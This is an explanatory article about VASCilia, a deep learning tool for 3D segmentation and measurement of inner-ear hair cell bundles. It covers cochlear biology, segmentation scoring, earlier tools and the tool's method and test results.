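# VASCilia, Yasmin Kassim's deep learning tool for measuring the hair cells of the inner ear

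## Hair cells, their bundles and why researchers measure them

VASCilia (Vision Analysis StereoCilia) is free software that finds and measures the sensory bundles on hearing cells in three-dimensional microscope images. Yasmin Kassim, a computer scientist and postdoctoral fellow, built it with colleagues in Uri Manor's laboratory at the University of California San Diego and trained it on images of mouse tissue, according to the university's *New AI Tool Accelerates Hearing Research with Unprecedented 3D Views*. The US National Science Foundation, which partly supports the group, featured the tool in a June 2026 podcast, *AI-driven tool targets hearing loss*.

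The hair cells that VASCilia measures sit in the cochlea, the fluid-filled spiral of the inner ear. They line the spiral in one row of inner hair cells and, beside it, three rows of outer hair cells. Humans have only about 3,500 inner and 12,000 outer hair cells, according to the review *Noise-Induced Hearing Loss* (2023). Inner hair cells pass the sound signal to the auditory nerve, while outer hair cells amplify the vibration, as Jia, Li and Li (2025) explain in *Molecular identity of the mechanotransduction machinery in inner ear hair cells*. Hearing depends heavily on this amplification. In *Hair cell loss*, Cortada, Levano and Bodmer (2026) cite experiments on mice without prestin, the motor protein of the outer hair cells, whose hearing thresholds rose by 40 to 60 decibels.

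Each hair cell has roughly 100 stereocilia on top, which together form its bundle. Stereocilia are stiff protrusions of the cell itself, not hairs, and are full of filaments of the protein actin. From above, the bundle of an outer hair cell looks like a V (some authors see a W), and that of an inner hair cell is closer to a straight line. From the side, the rows of stereocilia rise like a staircase.

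The staircase turns movement into a signal. A fine filament, the tip link, runs from the top of each shorter stereocilium to the side of its taller neighbour. Sound moves the tissue under the hair cells, which bends the bundles. Bending towards the tall side tightens the tip links, which pull open ion channels near the tips of the stereocilia. Potassium and calcium ions flow into the cell, the voltage across its membrane changes, and the cell releases a chemical transmitter onto the nerve fibres at its base. According to the review *Pharmacological Approaches to Hearing Loss* (2024), a displacement of nanometres is enough to start this process, and a push in the opposite direction has the opposite electrical effect.

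### Height and direction

Hair cells at the base of the cochlea respond best to high-pitched sound, and those at the apex to low-pitched sound. Biologists call this arrangement tonotopy. The bundles also become taller and contain fewer stereocilia from base to apex. UC San Diego compares them to harp strings, with the long ones giving the low notes.

The comparison fits the order of the sizes but oversimplifies the mechanism. In *Stiffness and tension gradients of the hair cell's tip-link complex*, Tobin, Chaiyasitdhi and colleagues (2019) pushed on single bundles in the rat cochlea with a calibrated jet of fluid. In outer hair cells, bundles at the place for 4 kilohertz were more than three times as stiff as those at the place for 1 kilohertz (8.6 against 2.5 millinewtons per metre). In inner hair cells, stiffness roughly doubled over the same stretch. A short bundle with many stereocilia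 should be stiffer than a tall one with few, but the individual springs that pull on the channels were also stiffer at higher pitches. Tobin and colleagues do not think the bundle alone tunes a hair cell.

Because of tonotopy, a bundle's height in micrometres means little on its own. A height that is normal at the base could count as stunted at the apex, so a comparison between healthy and deaf animals has to match both the place along the cochlea and the type of cell. The bundle's shape also changes along the spiral. In young mice, the V opens wider at the base than towards the apex, according to *Developmental Gene Expression Profiling along the Tonotopic Axis of the Mouse Cochlea* (2012).

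The direction a bundle faces is also worth measuring. Only a push towards the tall side opens the channels, so a bundle that faces backwards responds in the wrong half of each vibration. In a healthy cochlea, neighbouring bundles all point towards the outer edge of the spiral, and this shared direction is called planar cell polarity (PCP). Jarysta, Nemelka and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive correction of auditory hair cell orientation*, express a bundle's direction as an angle from the long axis of the cochlea, with 90 degrees for a correct bundle and 270 for a reversed one.

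Measurements of bundle angle need to include the animal's age because the angle can change during development. In Jarysta and colleagues' mice without VANGL1 and VANGL2, two of the proteins that coordinate direction between cells, many bundles pointed backwards shortly before birth, but nearly all pointed roughly the right way five days after birth. Mice without a different protein, GPR156, never correct their reversed bundles, which are mainly in the first two rows of outer hair cells. These mice also have impaired hearing. Jarysta and colleagues consider the reversed bundles a probable root cause of the impairment, though the surrounding supporting cells are also misshapen and probably contribute.

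### How bundles come to harm

According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Deafness and hearing loss* (2026), 430 million people, over 5% of the world's population, need rehabilitation for disabling hearing loss, which means a loss of more than 35 decibels in the better ear. That figure includes people whose hearing loss has other causes, such as ear infections or impacted wax, as well as those with damaged bundles, though bundle damage is a common cause.

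Mutations in at least 156 genes can cause hearing loss without other symptoms, according to Cortada and colleagues, and many of these genes act in hair cells. Some control the length of stereocilia. *Control of stereocilia length during development of hair bundles* (Krey, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) lists five, including *Eps8*, in which mutations leave short stereocilia and hardly any staircase. Other genes encode proteins that hold the bundle together. *Cdh23* encodes part of the tip link, and mice with two defective copies can have malformed bundles and be deaf from birth.

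Noise damages hair cells faster, and some of the damage heals. Wagner, Im and colleagues (2023), in *Repair of noise-induced damage to stereocilia F-actin cores is facilitated by XIRP2*, exposed mice to two hours of noise at 120 decibels and looked for gaps in the actin core of the stereocilia. The share of inner hair cells with such gaps was 4.89% before the noise, 21.39% an hour afterwards, 12.80% after eight hours and 4.00% after a week. The number of dead cells did not rise significantly, and the cells did not shed their tall stereocilia, which suggests that the share fell because gaps were repaired and not because damaged cells dropped out of the count.

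Stereocilia can grow longer in old age. *Molecular and cytological profiling of biological aging* (2022) reports that in 22-month-old mice, some inner hair cells near the apex had individual stereocilia 12 to 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long, up to five times the normal length. Most outer hair cells in that region were gone. An average height could fail to show this disorder if some stereocilia shrink while others overgrow.

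Mammals do not replace cochlear hair cells that die, so it matters whether the cells stop working before they die. Cortada and colleagues argue that hearing usually declines before the cells die, because their stereocilia or nerve connections deteriorate first. They cite a range of deaf mouse strains whose hair cells are still present after hearing is lost, and a noise study in which immediate damage to stereocilia was the best predictor of how much hearing the animals permanently lost. If they are right, measuring bundles could reveal damage while the cells can still be saved, which counting surviving cells would not do.

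Evidence from people is more limited because researchers can examine the human inner ear only after death, often decades after the hearing loss began. Cortada and colleagues cite work on such tissue in which hair cell loss predicted age-related hearing loss better than older explanations did. They contrast it with a study of human stereocilia in which bundle damage matched the hearing loss better than cell death did, but only one of the donors in that study had a hearing test on record. In some deaf mice, the original fault is in the connection between hair cell and nerve, which an image of the bundle cannot show.

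### From tissue to image stack

The images show dead tissue. In *VASCilia is an open-source, deep learning-based tool for 3D analysis*, Kassim, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) took cochleas from mice 5 and 21 days old and left them overnight in paraformaldehyde, a fixative that locks proteins in place. They then dissected the tissue and made its membranes permeable with a detergent. They stained it for half an hour with phalloidin, a compound that binds to actin filaments, labeled with a fluorescent dye. After washing the tissue, they mounted it under a thin glass coverslip.

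A confocal microscope scans such a sample point by point with a laser and blocks most of the light from above and below the plane in focus, which produces a sharp image of one thin layer. It then refocuses slightly deeper and scans again, building up a stack of images. Each pixel in these stacks covered 43 by 43 nanometres, and the step in depth was 110 nanometres. (The paper gives the step as "0.110 nm", about the width of an atom, so the unit must be a slip for micrometres.) A stack is therefore made up of volume elements, or voxels, each about two and a half times as deep as it is wide, and a single bundle extends through several layers.

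A brightness threshold, which keeps every voxel above a chosen value and discards the rest, does not isolate the bundles in phalloidin-stained tissue, because phalloidin marks actin wherever it is. It also stains the junctions between cells and the cuticular plate, a dense mat of actin just beneath the bundle where the stereocilia are rooted. Any threshold high enough to remove these structures also removes the faint bundles. The signal also weakens in the deeper layers as the tissue scatters light, so no single threshold suits the whole stack. Even with perfect contrast, two touching bundles would appear as one bright blob, because brightness does not show where one cell ends and the next begins.

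### What a neural network learns

A convolutional neural network learns from examples instead of using the brightness rule. For VASCilia, people traced bundles by hand, one image layer at a time, and gave each bundle its own number. The network consists of layers of small filters, which are grids of numbers. Each filter slides across the image and produces a high value wherever the local pattern resembles its own. The first layers typically respond to edges and spots, and later layers combine these responses into larger shapes, such as the arm of a V. During training, a program compares the network's output with the tracings, calculates how much each number in the filters contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. The program repeats these steps many thousands of times.

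The network learns what a bundle looks like from the statistical patterns in hand-drawn tracings, including the habits of the people who drew them, rather than from a written definition.

A large network can also memorise its training images, scoring almost perfectly on them but poorly on new ones, so researchers keep some labelled images apart and use them only for the final test. Neighbouring layers of an image stack are almost identical, so if layer 12 is used for training and layer 13 for the test, the network is tested on an image much like one it has already seen. Kassim and colleagues avoided this by dividing their images by whole stacks, with 30 for training, 5 for validation (checks during development) and 10 for the test. This guards against memorised stacks but doesn't show how well the network handles tissue from another laboratory, where the stain or the microscope may differ.

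Networks also differ in their output. A detection network draws a box around each object, which is enough to count and locate cells. However, a box around a V-shaped bundle also includes the empty space between the arms and, where the rows are tight, part of the neighbouring bundle. Segmentation marks the pixels that belong to an object, and 3D instance segmentation labels every voxel by the bundle it belongs to. A program can then compute each bundle's volume, height or direction, or add up the brightness of a second stain inside that bundle alone.

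### How to score an outline

Researchers judge an outline by comparing it with one drawn by hand. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two outlines share divided by the volume they cover together. Suppose a person marks 1,000 voxels as one bundle, the software marks 900, and 800 voxels are in both outlines. Together they cover 1,000 + 900 − 800 = 1,100 voxels, so the IoU is 800 / 1,100, or about 0.73. IoU ranges from 0 for outlines that do not overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

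IoU describes one bundle. To score a whole stack one first has to decide what counts as a hit, and a common choice is an IoU of at least 0.5. Say the stack contains 50 real bundles and the software draws 48 outlines, of which 45 are hits. Three outlines are then false alarms, and five real bundles have no match. Precision, the share of outlines that are right, is 45/48, or 0.94. Recall, the share of real bundles found, is 45/50, or 0.90. The F1 score combines them:

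F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.92

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Software that drew only one outline, even a perfect one, would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.02, so its F1 would be about 0.04. F1 also leaves out the background, which is sensible because nearly all of a stack is background, and credit for recognising it would make any program look good.

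An F1 score means little without the IoU cut-off used to calculate it. The outline of the bundle with an IoU of 0.73 counts as a hit at a cut-off of 0.5, but at 0.75 it counts as a false alarm and the real bundle counts as missed. A cut-off of 0.5 is not demanding, since two outlines of equal size reach it when they share only two thirds of their volume. IoU is an even worse guide to whether the height is right, because the tip of a bundle contains few voxels and an outline that cuts it off loses very little IoU but gives the wrong height.

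## How hair cells and bundles were measured before VASCilia

The height of a bundle is the distance from the base to the tip of its tallest stereocilium. Before VASCilia, researchers usually found those two points by eye. Programs that automatically analyse images of hair cells have existed since at least 2009, but most of their developers wanted to count or locate cells rather than measure bundle height.

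### Measuring a bundle by hand

The usual tool is Fiji, a free program for viewing and measuring microscope images. Kassim and colleagues describe the procedure their two human observers followed. The observer picks out the tallest stereocilium in a bundle and places a marker at its base. The marker has three coordinates: two for the position within the image and one for the layer of the stack. The observer then scrolls through the layers to the tip of the same stereocilium and places a second marker there. The height follows from Pythagoras' theorem in three dimensions:

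height = √(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)

Here Δx, Δy and Δz are the differences between the two markers, converted to micrometres. If the tip lies 12 pixels across, 45 pixels up and 18 layers away from the base, with pixels of 0.043 micrometres and layers 0.110 micrometres apart, the differences are 0.52, 1.94 and 1.98 micrometres, and the height is 2.8 micrometres. Many programs first flatten the stack into a single picture by keeping only the brightest value in each column of voxels (a maximum projection). This removes Δz, so the same stereocilium measures only 2.0 micrometres.

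The arithmetic is exact, but the observer has to judge where to place the two points. This means deciding which stereocilium is tallest, following it past similar-looking neighbours, and deciding where it ends and the equally bright cuticular plate begins. Each bundle takes several minutes, so nobody measures a whole cochlea this way. Even for simple counting, researchers commonly sample short stretches at the base, middle and apex and ignore the rest, as Buswinka, Osgood and colleagues (2023) point out in *The hair cell analysis toolbox is a precise and fully automated pipeline*.

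### What a few carefully measured cells revealed

In their 2023 study of stereocilia length, Krey and colleagues followed inner hair cells near the apex of the mouse cochlea from birth to three weeks of age. They used structured illumination microscopy, which lights the tissue with a fine pattern and computes extra detail from the resulting images. Its resolution was about 150 nanometres, compared with roughly 230 for a typical confocal microscope.

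The researchers measured the length, width and volume of each stereocilium from a 3D surface built by the commercial program Imaris, rather than by placing markers by hand. This worked reliably for the two tallest rows, but the shorter rows needed carefully chosen settings and manual editing. For most measurements they used only the ten central stereocilia in a row, because those at the edges are shorter during development. They measured 22 to 24 cells from four cochleas at each age.

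The tallest row of stereocilia did not lengthen for about eight days after birth, then nearly doubled in length by day 21. The second row shrank during that time and then stayed the same length. As a result, the step between the two rows grew from about 1 micrometre to more than 4. The change at day eight was abrupt, and earlier measurements had covered too few ages to show when it happened.

Krey and colleagues then looked at mice without CDH23 or PCDH15, the two proteins that form the tip link. The average length of the stereocilia barely changed, but neighbours in the same row differed by more than the usual 0.3 micrometres or so. Mice without TMIE, a protein the ion channels need in order to work, still have tip links. Their tallest row grew less than normal, but neighbours in the second row were still similar in length. The tip-link proteins therefore seem to coordinate the lengths of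 adjacent stereocilia as well as open the channels. The mutants also had the lengthening protein EPS8 at the tips of all their stereocilia, which suggests that the channel machinery normally keeps it away from the shorter rows.

A week after birth, the total volume of the bundle did not differ significantly between normal mice and mice lacking CDH23, PCDH15 or TMIE. The tip-link mutants' defect was in the variation within each bundle. VASCilia reports only one height per bundle, so it could easily miss this defect.

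### The first automatic outlines

A slice across the middle of a bundle shows each stereocilium as a bright dot. Bernardis and Yu (2009), in *Robust Segmentation by Cutting across A Stack of Gamma Transformed Images*, set out to outline these dots automatically. The standard technique at the time was the watershed algorithm, which treats brightness as the height of a landscape, floods it, and draws a boundary wherever water from two basins meets. Noise creates false basins, so the algorithm often cuts one stereocilium into several pieces.

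Bernardis and Yu compared pairs of pixels instead. A nearby pair of similar brightness gets a high "attraction" score, and a pair with a dark valley between them gets a high "repulsion" score. The program then divides the image so that pairs with high attraction tend to fall in the same region and pairs with high repulsion in different ones. It also makes copies of the image with the brightness values squared or raised to the fourth power, which narrows the bright peaks and brings out faint stereocilia. It combines the scores from all the copies.

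Bernardis and Yu's method needs no training images, but the user has to set the number of regions based on how many stereocilia they expect. To test it, Bernardis and Yu measured how much each region overlapped a disc of fixed size centred on the stereocilium's true position, which is only a rough substitute for a hand-drawn outline. Their method scored higher than watershed overall, but they published only the spread of scores, with no single accuracy figure.

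A year later, in *Structural Correspondence as A Contour Grouping Problem* (2010), Bernardis and Yu extended their work to three dimensions. They took six slices from each of 20 stacks and linked the dots from slice to slice into tubes, one per stereocilium. A dot could link to the next slice or the one after it, so a stereocilium that disappeared early produced a shorter tube. Linking about 60 tubes took around a second. The number of slices in a tube is a crude measure of height, but they did not convert it to micrometres. They also did not report how many links were correct.

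### Mapping the whole cochlea

The next tools dealt with whole cells. In *Cellular cartography of the organ of Corti based on optical tissue clearing* (2019), Urata, Iida and colleagues wanted to locate every hair cell in an intact mouse cochlea. They removed the calcium from the surrounding bone, made the tissue transparent with chemicals, and stained the hair cells with an antibody against MYO7A, a protein that fills the cell body. A two-photon microscope could then image the entire spiral in place.

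Their software straightens the spiral, using the row of inner hair cells as a guide, and then applies template matching, which slides a small sample picture of a hair cell through the image and records how closely each spot resembles the sample. For the inner hair cells, this gives about 50,000 candidates. One machine-learning model cuts them to about 1,000, and a second picks out the real cells. For the outer hair cells, two small neural networks assign candidates to rows and check any unusually wide gap for a cell the earlier steps missed.

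Urata and colleagues trained the models on ten cochleas. They tested them on ten others according to the methods section, but on four according to the main text. They compared the results with a manual count in which at least two of three people had to agree on each cell. The software found 98.8% of the outer hair cells and 97.9% of the inner ones, and 99.7% of its detections were correct. A 3D watershed program found only about three quarters of the cells.

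The method gives a 3D position for each cell and uses the size of the gaps to estimate how many outer hair cells have died. A single cochlea gave more than 2,500 cells, whereas Krey and colleagues had measured five or six. The complete map also showed damage that sampling can miss. Between two and four months of age, the density of lost cells roughly doubled at the extreme apex, although earlier studies had placed age-related loss mainly at the base. Urata and colleagues also compared the actin in individual cells and found less of it beside the gaps. But their voxels were about a micrometre wide, so a bundle 3 micrometres tall would span only three of them. The method also relies on a regular layout and fails where there is a fourth row of outer hair cells, according to Buswinka and colleagues.

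Cortada, Sauteur and colleagues at the University of Basel, in *A deep learning approach to quantify auditory hair cells* (2021), used an existing neural network called StarDist on flattened images. StarDist estimates the distance from a pixel to the edge of its object in a set of directions, then joins the endpoints to form a polygon. This works well for compact, rounded objects like cell bodies. The group published both the trained model and its training images. The model outlines each cell in two dimensions and gives a count, but it does not distinguish inner from outer hair cells. This limits its usefulness in studies of damage, because ageing and noise kill far more outer hair cells than inner ones.

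### The Hair Cell Analysis Toolbox

The most thoroughly tested of the counting tools came from Artur Indzhykulian's laboratory at Mass Eye and Ear in Boston. *The Hair Cell Analysis Toolbox* (Buswinka, Rosenberg and Indzhykulian, 2021) described the first version, which also segmented hair cell bodies in 3D to measure each cell's fluorescence, for example to see which cells had taken up a gene therapy. For each voxel, a network estimated the centre of the cell it belonged to, and the program grouped voxels that pointed to the same centre. The version published in 2023 kept the counting but dropped the 3D segmentation.

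The published Toolbox uses Faster R-CNN, a detection network that proposes boxes that may contain an object and then classifies each one. It works on flattened images, ideally with one stain for the cell body and another for the bundle. Cell bodies overlap when the stack is flattened, so annotators drew the training boxes around the bundle and the cuticular plate. The training set had 26,525 cells in 201 images from mice, humans and guinea pigs. For each cell, the network returns a box, a type (inner or outer) and a confidence score.

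When an image shows the whole spiral, the Toolbox also fits a curve through the hair cells and converts each cell's position along the curve into the pitch it responds to best. The result is a cochleogram, a graph of cell numbers along the cochlea, usually ready in under 90 seconds.

Buswinka and colleagues report that the Toolbox correctly found 98.6% of just over 20,000 cells in eight cochleas outside the training set. They also used eight hand-labelled cochleas to choose the program's default cut-offs. If these were the same eight, the 98.6% is slightly too high. A second test used 88 images from 15 published studies, some showing tissue damaged by noise, blasts or drugs. The Toolbox found 98.6% of the outer and 96.9% of the inner hair cells and made no errors on 62 of the images, but the team had first adjusted the brightness and scale of each image to get the best result.

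They then repeated the analysis of two drug studies. The Toolbox counted 7.3% too few cells in one and 1.47% too many in the other, and its counts supported the original conclusion both times. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies had also supplied training images, and missed cells and false detections can cancel out in a total. The Toolbox cannot count lost cells, since the team found no reliable sign of where a dead cell had been.

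Indzhykulian's laboratory later released a much larger collection of labelled images, described in *Large-scale annotated dataset for cochlear hair cell detection and classification* (Buswinka, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It contains 645 images with 107,519 hair cells from mice, rats, guinea pigs, pigs, primates and humans. To speed up the labelling, the team used a preliminary network to propose boxes around the cells, corrected the boxes by hand, and trained a better network on them. About 87% of the cells are from mice, and Indzhykulian's laboratory supplied more than two fifths of the total. Uri Manor's laboratory, where Kassim built VASCilia, contributed 14 images.

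The collection is large, but it could not be used to train a program to outline bundles in 3D because its labels are only boxes on flattened images. Buswinka and colleagues mention that a more sophisticated analysis might reveal disarray of the bundles.

### Measuring direction automatically

PCP Auto Count, a Fiji plugin by Stansak, Baum and colleagues (2024), counts cells and measures which way they face. Kassim and colleagues explain that it detects the top surface of each hair cell, called the "chunk", and the fonticulus, a small gap in the actin of that surface, called the "cave". The line between their centres gives the cell's direction, so the plugin does not need the outline of the bundle.

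The plugin needs a visible cave, or fonticulus. Kassim and colleagues found it ineffective on their own images because the caves were unclear, especially at low contrast. They give no error rates for this trial, and the plugin might well work better on images with clearer caves.

### Was VASCilia the first?

Kassim and colleagues call VASCilia the first software designed specifically for 3D segmentation of stereocilia bundles. They argue that earlier automatic tools located cells or drew boxes but did not outline each bundle in 3D, so they could not measure its height or volume. The earlier papers support this if "bundle" means the whole bundle and "automatic" excludes programs that need manual editing.

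The claim is too broad without those two conditions. Bernardis and Yu had traced stereocilia through an image stack in 2010, though one at a time and without reporting heights. Kassim and colleagues cite Bernardis and Yu's 2009 paper but not this later work. The 2021 version of the Toolbox outlined the bodies of hair cells in 3D rather than their bundles. The newer *CochleaNet* by Roos, Meric Diniz and colleagues (2025) does the same for inner hair cells.

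Krey and colleagues used Imaris to obtain the length, width and volume of stereocilia from 3D surfaces. Kassim and colleagues class that work as manual segmentation, but Imaris computed the surfaces, and people chose the settings and edited the difficult ones. Kassim and colleagues also object that commercial programs such as Imaris are expensive, make it hard to see how their models work and are poorly suited to densely packed bundles. Krey and colleagues did have to edit the surfaces for the short rows, which fits the last objection, but their results for the two tall rows show that such software can measure stereocilia well when skilled people use it.

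Kassim and colleagues describe the Toolbox as "limited" to boxes. Two of them, Indzhykulian and David Rosenberg, also worked on the Toolbox. But boxes are enough for the question the Toolbox was built to answer. If a drug kills hair cells, the main result is how many survive and where, which can't be determined from the height of the survivors' bundles. Counting also works with much coarser images. The Toolbox performs best with pixels about 290 nanometres wide, while Kassim and colleagues' stacks have pixels 43 nanometres wide and so need about 45 times as many in every layer to cover the same area.

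## The first version in 2024 and how it outlines each bundle

VASCilia's network needed hand-drawn outlines to learn from. Kassim and colleagues call their collection of these outlines the first public one of its kind, so Manor's laboratory had to make the training data as well as the software.

Manor already knew the biology, having been first author of a 2011 paper on how two proteins, myosin XVa and whirlin, depend on EPS8 to regulate the length of stereocilia. According to UC San Diego, Kassim has a doctorate in computer engineering from the University of Missouri–Columbia and previously worked at the US National Institutes of Health and at Akoya Biosciences, a tissue-imaging company. Kassim's current Schmidt AI in Science fellowship is from the 2025–2027 round, so it began after the first version of VASCilia came out.

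Most of Kassim's earlier papers are about finding small or crowded objects in images. The publication list on Kassim's website, *Peer-Reviewed Journals and Conferences*, includes papers on blood vessels in the retina, nerve cells in zebrafish and birds in infrared drone video. The closest forerunner of VASCilia is RBCNet, a program that counts red blood cells in smears from malaria patients. Kassim, Palaniappan and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Clustering-Based Dual Deep Learning Architecture for Detecting Red Blood Cells*.

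Blood cells in a smear touch and overlap, so a program that only separates cells from background produces clumps. RBCNet uses one network to mark the clumps, then passes each clump to Faster R-CNN, a detection network also used by the Hair Cell Analysis Toolbox, which draws a box around every cell. It detected cells with over 97% accuracy on test images containing nearly 200,000 labelled cells from 193 people. Separating bundles is a similar problem, but a thin smear is almost flat, while VASCilia has to follow each bundle through the depth of the tissue.

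Users can install the plugin from the Python Package Index (PyPI). According to its page there, *VASCilia (Vision Analysis StereoCilia)*, Kassim designed the plugin, wrote all the code and proofread the hand-drawn outlines. David Rosenberg took the images, and five undergraduates worked with Kassim on the outlines: Samia Rahman, Ibraheem Al Shammaa, Samer Salim, Zhuoling Huang and Kevin Huang. Samprita Das and Alma Renero measured bundle heights by hand to check the software. Manor conceived and supervised the project.

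Kassim, Rosenberg and colleagues posted the first paper on the tool, *VASCilia (Vision Analysis StereoCilia)*, as a preprint on 17 June 2024. In the first version, users opened a stack of images, manually removed the useless ones at either end and rotated the rest, then pressed a button to outline the bundles and deleted any outlines they did not want. The team automated the trimming and rotation in version 1.1.0, according to PyPI. Every later measurement starts from these outlines, and Kassim and colleagues acknowledge that none can be more accurate than the outlines.

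### The hand-drawn outlines

The annotators worked in CVAT, a free program for labelling images and video. They drew a polygon around a bundle in one image, and a tracking feature copied it into the following images, where they adjusted it. This saved a lot of drawing, since a single stack can contain up to 60 bundles, which means around 1,000 separate outlines across all its images, according to PyPI. Kassim and the biologists who had taken the images then checked and corrected the results.

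The paper reports five annotators. PyPI lists six (the five students and Kassim), so the paper's count may include only the students.

The team outlined the bundles in 45 stacks from five-day-old (P5) mice for training, validation and testing. It also released ten more stacks, from 21-day-old (P21) mice, but did not use them in the experiment that produced the published scores.

| Set | Stacks | Inner hair cell bundles | Outer hair cell bundles | Total |
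|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 | 270 | 940 | 1,210 |
| Validation | 5 | 47 | 170 | 217 |
| Test | 10 | 93 | 350 | 443 |
| All P5 | 45 | 410 | 1,460 | 1,870 |
| P21 | 10 | 92 | 243 | 335 |
| Released collection | 55 | 502 | 1,703 | 2,205 |

The preprint's abstract reports 1,870 bundles in "approximately 55" stacks, but 1,870 is the count for the 45 P5 stacks. Kassim and colleagues had corrected the total to 502 inner and 1,703 outer bundles by September 2025, when they posted a revised preprint.

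Almost four fifths of the P5 bundles belong to outer hair cells, and the segmentation scores combine inner and outer hair cells. Poor segmentation of inner hair cells alone would therefore lower the scores only slightly, although biologists often study the two types separately.

### Outlining one image at a time

VASCilia outlines the bundles in each image of the stack separately, rather than segmenting the stack as a single 3D object. A second program then matches the outlines that belong to the same bundle.

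VASCilia outlines each bundle with Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN. It begins with ResNet50, a 50-layer network with shortcuts that let information skip some layers, which makes it easier to train. The output of the later layers is good for recognising whole objects but too coarse to place an edge precisely, so a feature pyramid network combines it with the finer output of earlier layers. The combined output suits both small and large bundles.

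Like Faster R-CNN, the network then proposes boxes and estimates how likely each is to contain a bundle. A further branch, which Faster R-CNN lacks, decides which pixels inside the box belong to the bundle. VASCilia keeps only detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. (This has nothing to do with the IoU cut-off of 0.5 used in the tests.)

The network makes a new mask for every box, so it can separate bundles that touch. Even when one arm of a V-shaped bundle reaches into its neighbour's box, the network can leave that arm out of the neighbour's mask.

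Kassim and colleagues started with a network that had already learned to outline people, animals and household objects in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its filters for edges and textures are also useful in pictures of bundles, even though bundles look nothing like these objects. They then trained the network on bundles for 50,000 steps, with "stereocilia bundle" as the only type of object to find.

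Working image by image makes this head start possible, because COCO consists of flat photographs. It also makes better use of a small collection. The 30 stacks would be very few examples for a network that takes in whole stacks, but they contain many thousands of flat outlines. The disadvantage is that the network gets no depth information. A person unsure about a faint patch can scroll up and down to see whether it continues, but Mask R-CNN has only the one image.

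### Linking the outlines through the stack

After this step, a bundle that appears in ten images has ten separate outlines. The second program links them from one depth to the next, much as video software follows a moving car from frame to frame.

The program gives each outline in the first image its own track, a running record of one bundle. In the next image, it counts the pixels each new outline shares with the latest outline in every track, and adds the new outline to the track with the largest overlap. An outline with no significant overlap starts a new track, though Kassim and colleagues do not say how much overlap counts as significant. If several outlines overlap most with the same track, the one with the largest overlap is added to it, and the others may start their own tracks. At the end of the stack, each track becomes one numbered 3D bundle.

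In an invented example, the network outlines two touching bundles in the first image, and the program opens track 1 for the left bundle and track 2 for the right. In the second image, the left outline shares 520 pixels with track 1 and, because the bundles touch, 40 with track 2. It joins track 1, where the overlap is larger. The right outline shares 430 pixels with track 2 and none with track 1, so it joins track 2.

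In the third image, the stain is faint at the point of the right bundle's V, and the network mistakes its two arms for separate bundles. There are now three outlines for two tracks:

| Outline in the third image | Pixels shared with track 1 | Pixels shared with track 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bundle | 450 | 30 | Joins track 1 |
| Right bundle, left arm | 60 | 180 | Starts track 3 |
| Right bundle, right arm | 0 | 210 | Joins track 2 |

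Both arms overlap most with track 2, but the right arm overlaps it more, so it gets that track's number. The left arm is wrongly labeled as a third bundle, and the real right bundle is missing an arm in this image. If the next image shows the V intact again, the error is small and the user can delete the extra label, but if the arms stay separate through the rest of the stack, a large part of the bundle ends up under the wrong number.

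The reverse mistake is harder to notice because the number of bundles can still be right. Suppose the network draws a single outline around both bundles in the third image. That outline can join only one track, so one bundle gains its neighbour's pixels and the other gets none. If this continues to the last image, the program reports one bundle that is too big and one that stops too early.

Manor's images are so close together in depth that a bundle leaning sideways is unlikely to drift into its neighbour's track. A bundle leaning at 45 degrees moves sideways by 110 nanometres from one image to the next, which is less than three pixels. The risk is higher in stacks with wider gaps between images. If the network misses a bundle in one image, the track can still pick it up further down because it keeps the bundle's last known position.

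The linking step is simple and fast, but it never revises a decision. If the program joins the wrong outlines in the fourth image, it does not correct the mistake even when the tenth image makes it obvious. Kassim and colleagues give no separate error rate for this step, so their test scores combine its mistakes with those of Mask R-CNN.

### How well it found the bundles

For the test, Kassim and colleagues sorted the ten held-out stacks by difficulty. Six were typical, with well-separated rows and little overlap, and four were complex, with crowded or overlapping bundles, noise or uneven contrast. They compared the software's 3D outlines with the hand-drawn ones at IoU cut-offs from 0.1 to 1. If two of the software's outlines covered parts of the same real bundle, only the one with more overlap could count as a hit, and the other counted as a false alarm.

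At a cut-off of 0.5, the average F1 was 99.4% on the typical stacks and 95.7% on the complex ones. The average accuracy was 98.8% and 91.9%, respectively.

"Accuracy" has an unusual meaning here. It normally includes true negatives, the cases in which a program correctly finds nothing. Kassim and colleagues leave these out, as F1 does, which gives:

accuracy = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

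(The formula printed in the preprint also omits the misses from the denominator, apparently by mistake. The formula in the published paper includes them.) For the earlier example of 45 hits, 3 false alarms and 5 misses, this accuracy is 45/53, or 0.85, compared with an F1 of 0.92. Both scores use the same three counts, so one can be calculated from the other:

accuracy = F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 of 0.994 implies an accuracy of 0.988, which matches the reported figure. An F1 of 0.957 implies 0.918, slightly below the reported 0.919, as expected when both scores are averages over several stacks. The accuracy figures therefore add no evidence to the F1 figures, but they make the gap between easy and difficult stacks easier to see.

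The test stacks had about 44 bundles each, so an accuracy of 98.8% means roughly one error in every two stacks, and 91.9% means about four errors per stack. An error is either a missed bundle or a false detection. Someone checking the results by eye could correct that many in a few minutes. On this evidence, VASCilia is good at finding P5 bundles and telling them apart, even in poor images.

The evidence is limited, though. All ten test stacks came from five-day-old mice, and four stacks are not many for judging performance on difficult tissue. The scores also come from the network trained on 30 stacks, whereas the one users download was trained on all 45 and on additional images. Kassim and colleagues did not report how any other segmentation method performed on the same stacks. The RBCNet team, by contrast, had compared its program with 11 alternatives. Without such a comparison, it is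 unclear how much of the success is due to this design and how much to finally having good training data.

### Why stricter cut-offs lower the score

The number of hits stayed high up to an IoU cut-off of about 0.8 on the typical stacks and about 0.72 on the complex ones, then fell. Some fall is inevitable, since only a perfect match counts as a hit at a cut-off of 1.

The score falls quickly because each outline that drops below the cut-off counts as both a false alarm and a miss. Suppose the software outlines all 44 bundles in a stack, 40 with an IoU of 0.85 and four with an IoU of 0.78. At a cut-off of 0.75, all 44 are hits and F1 is 1. At 0.80, the four weaker outlines add four false alarms and four misses, so F1 drops to 0.91 and accuracy to 0.83.

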